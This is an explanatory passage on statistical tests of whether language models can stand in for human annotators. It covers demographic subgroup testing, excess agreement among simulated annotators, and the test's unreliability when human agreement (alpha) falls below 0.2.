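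Running the test separately for each group reduces this problem. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the test drew on all the annotators, but only Google's Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed narrowly among Latinx annotators. A chance failure is more likely across 13 tests than in one, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

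The standard test also accepts a model that makes a panel agree more than people do, and this excess agreement is the main fault of simulated annotators. In 49 of the 71 passes, the model raised agreement. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version that rejects models for too much agreement as well as too little, but it needs far more data. In simulations with 300 items, a model exactly as error-prone as the people passed only 52% of the time. Even a pass supports replacing only one label in three, because if one model's answer replaced all three, the panel would agree on every post.

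The test becomes unreliable when people hardly agree, because the margin is wide and the human labels are close to random. In simulations, a model that gave random labels never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed 6% to 12% of the time when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62% to 92% of the time below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

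That rules out many of the tasks for which a developer might want varied opinions. Only four of the ten tasks in Li and colleagues' study reached 0.2, and irony, sarcasm and humour were all below 0.1.
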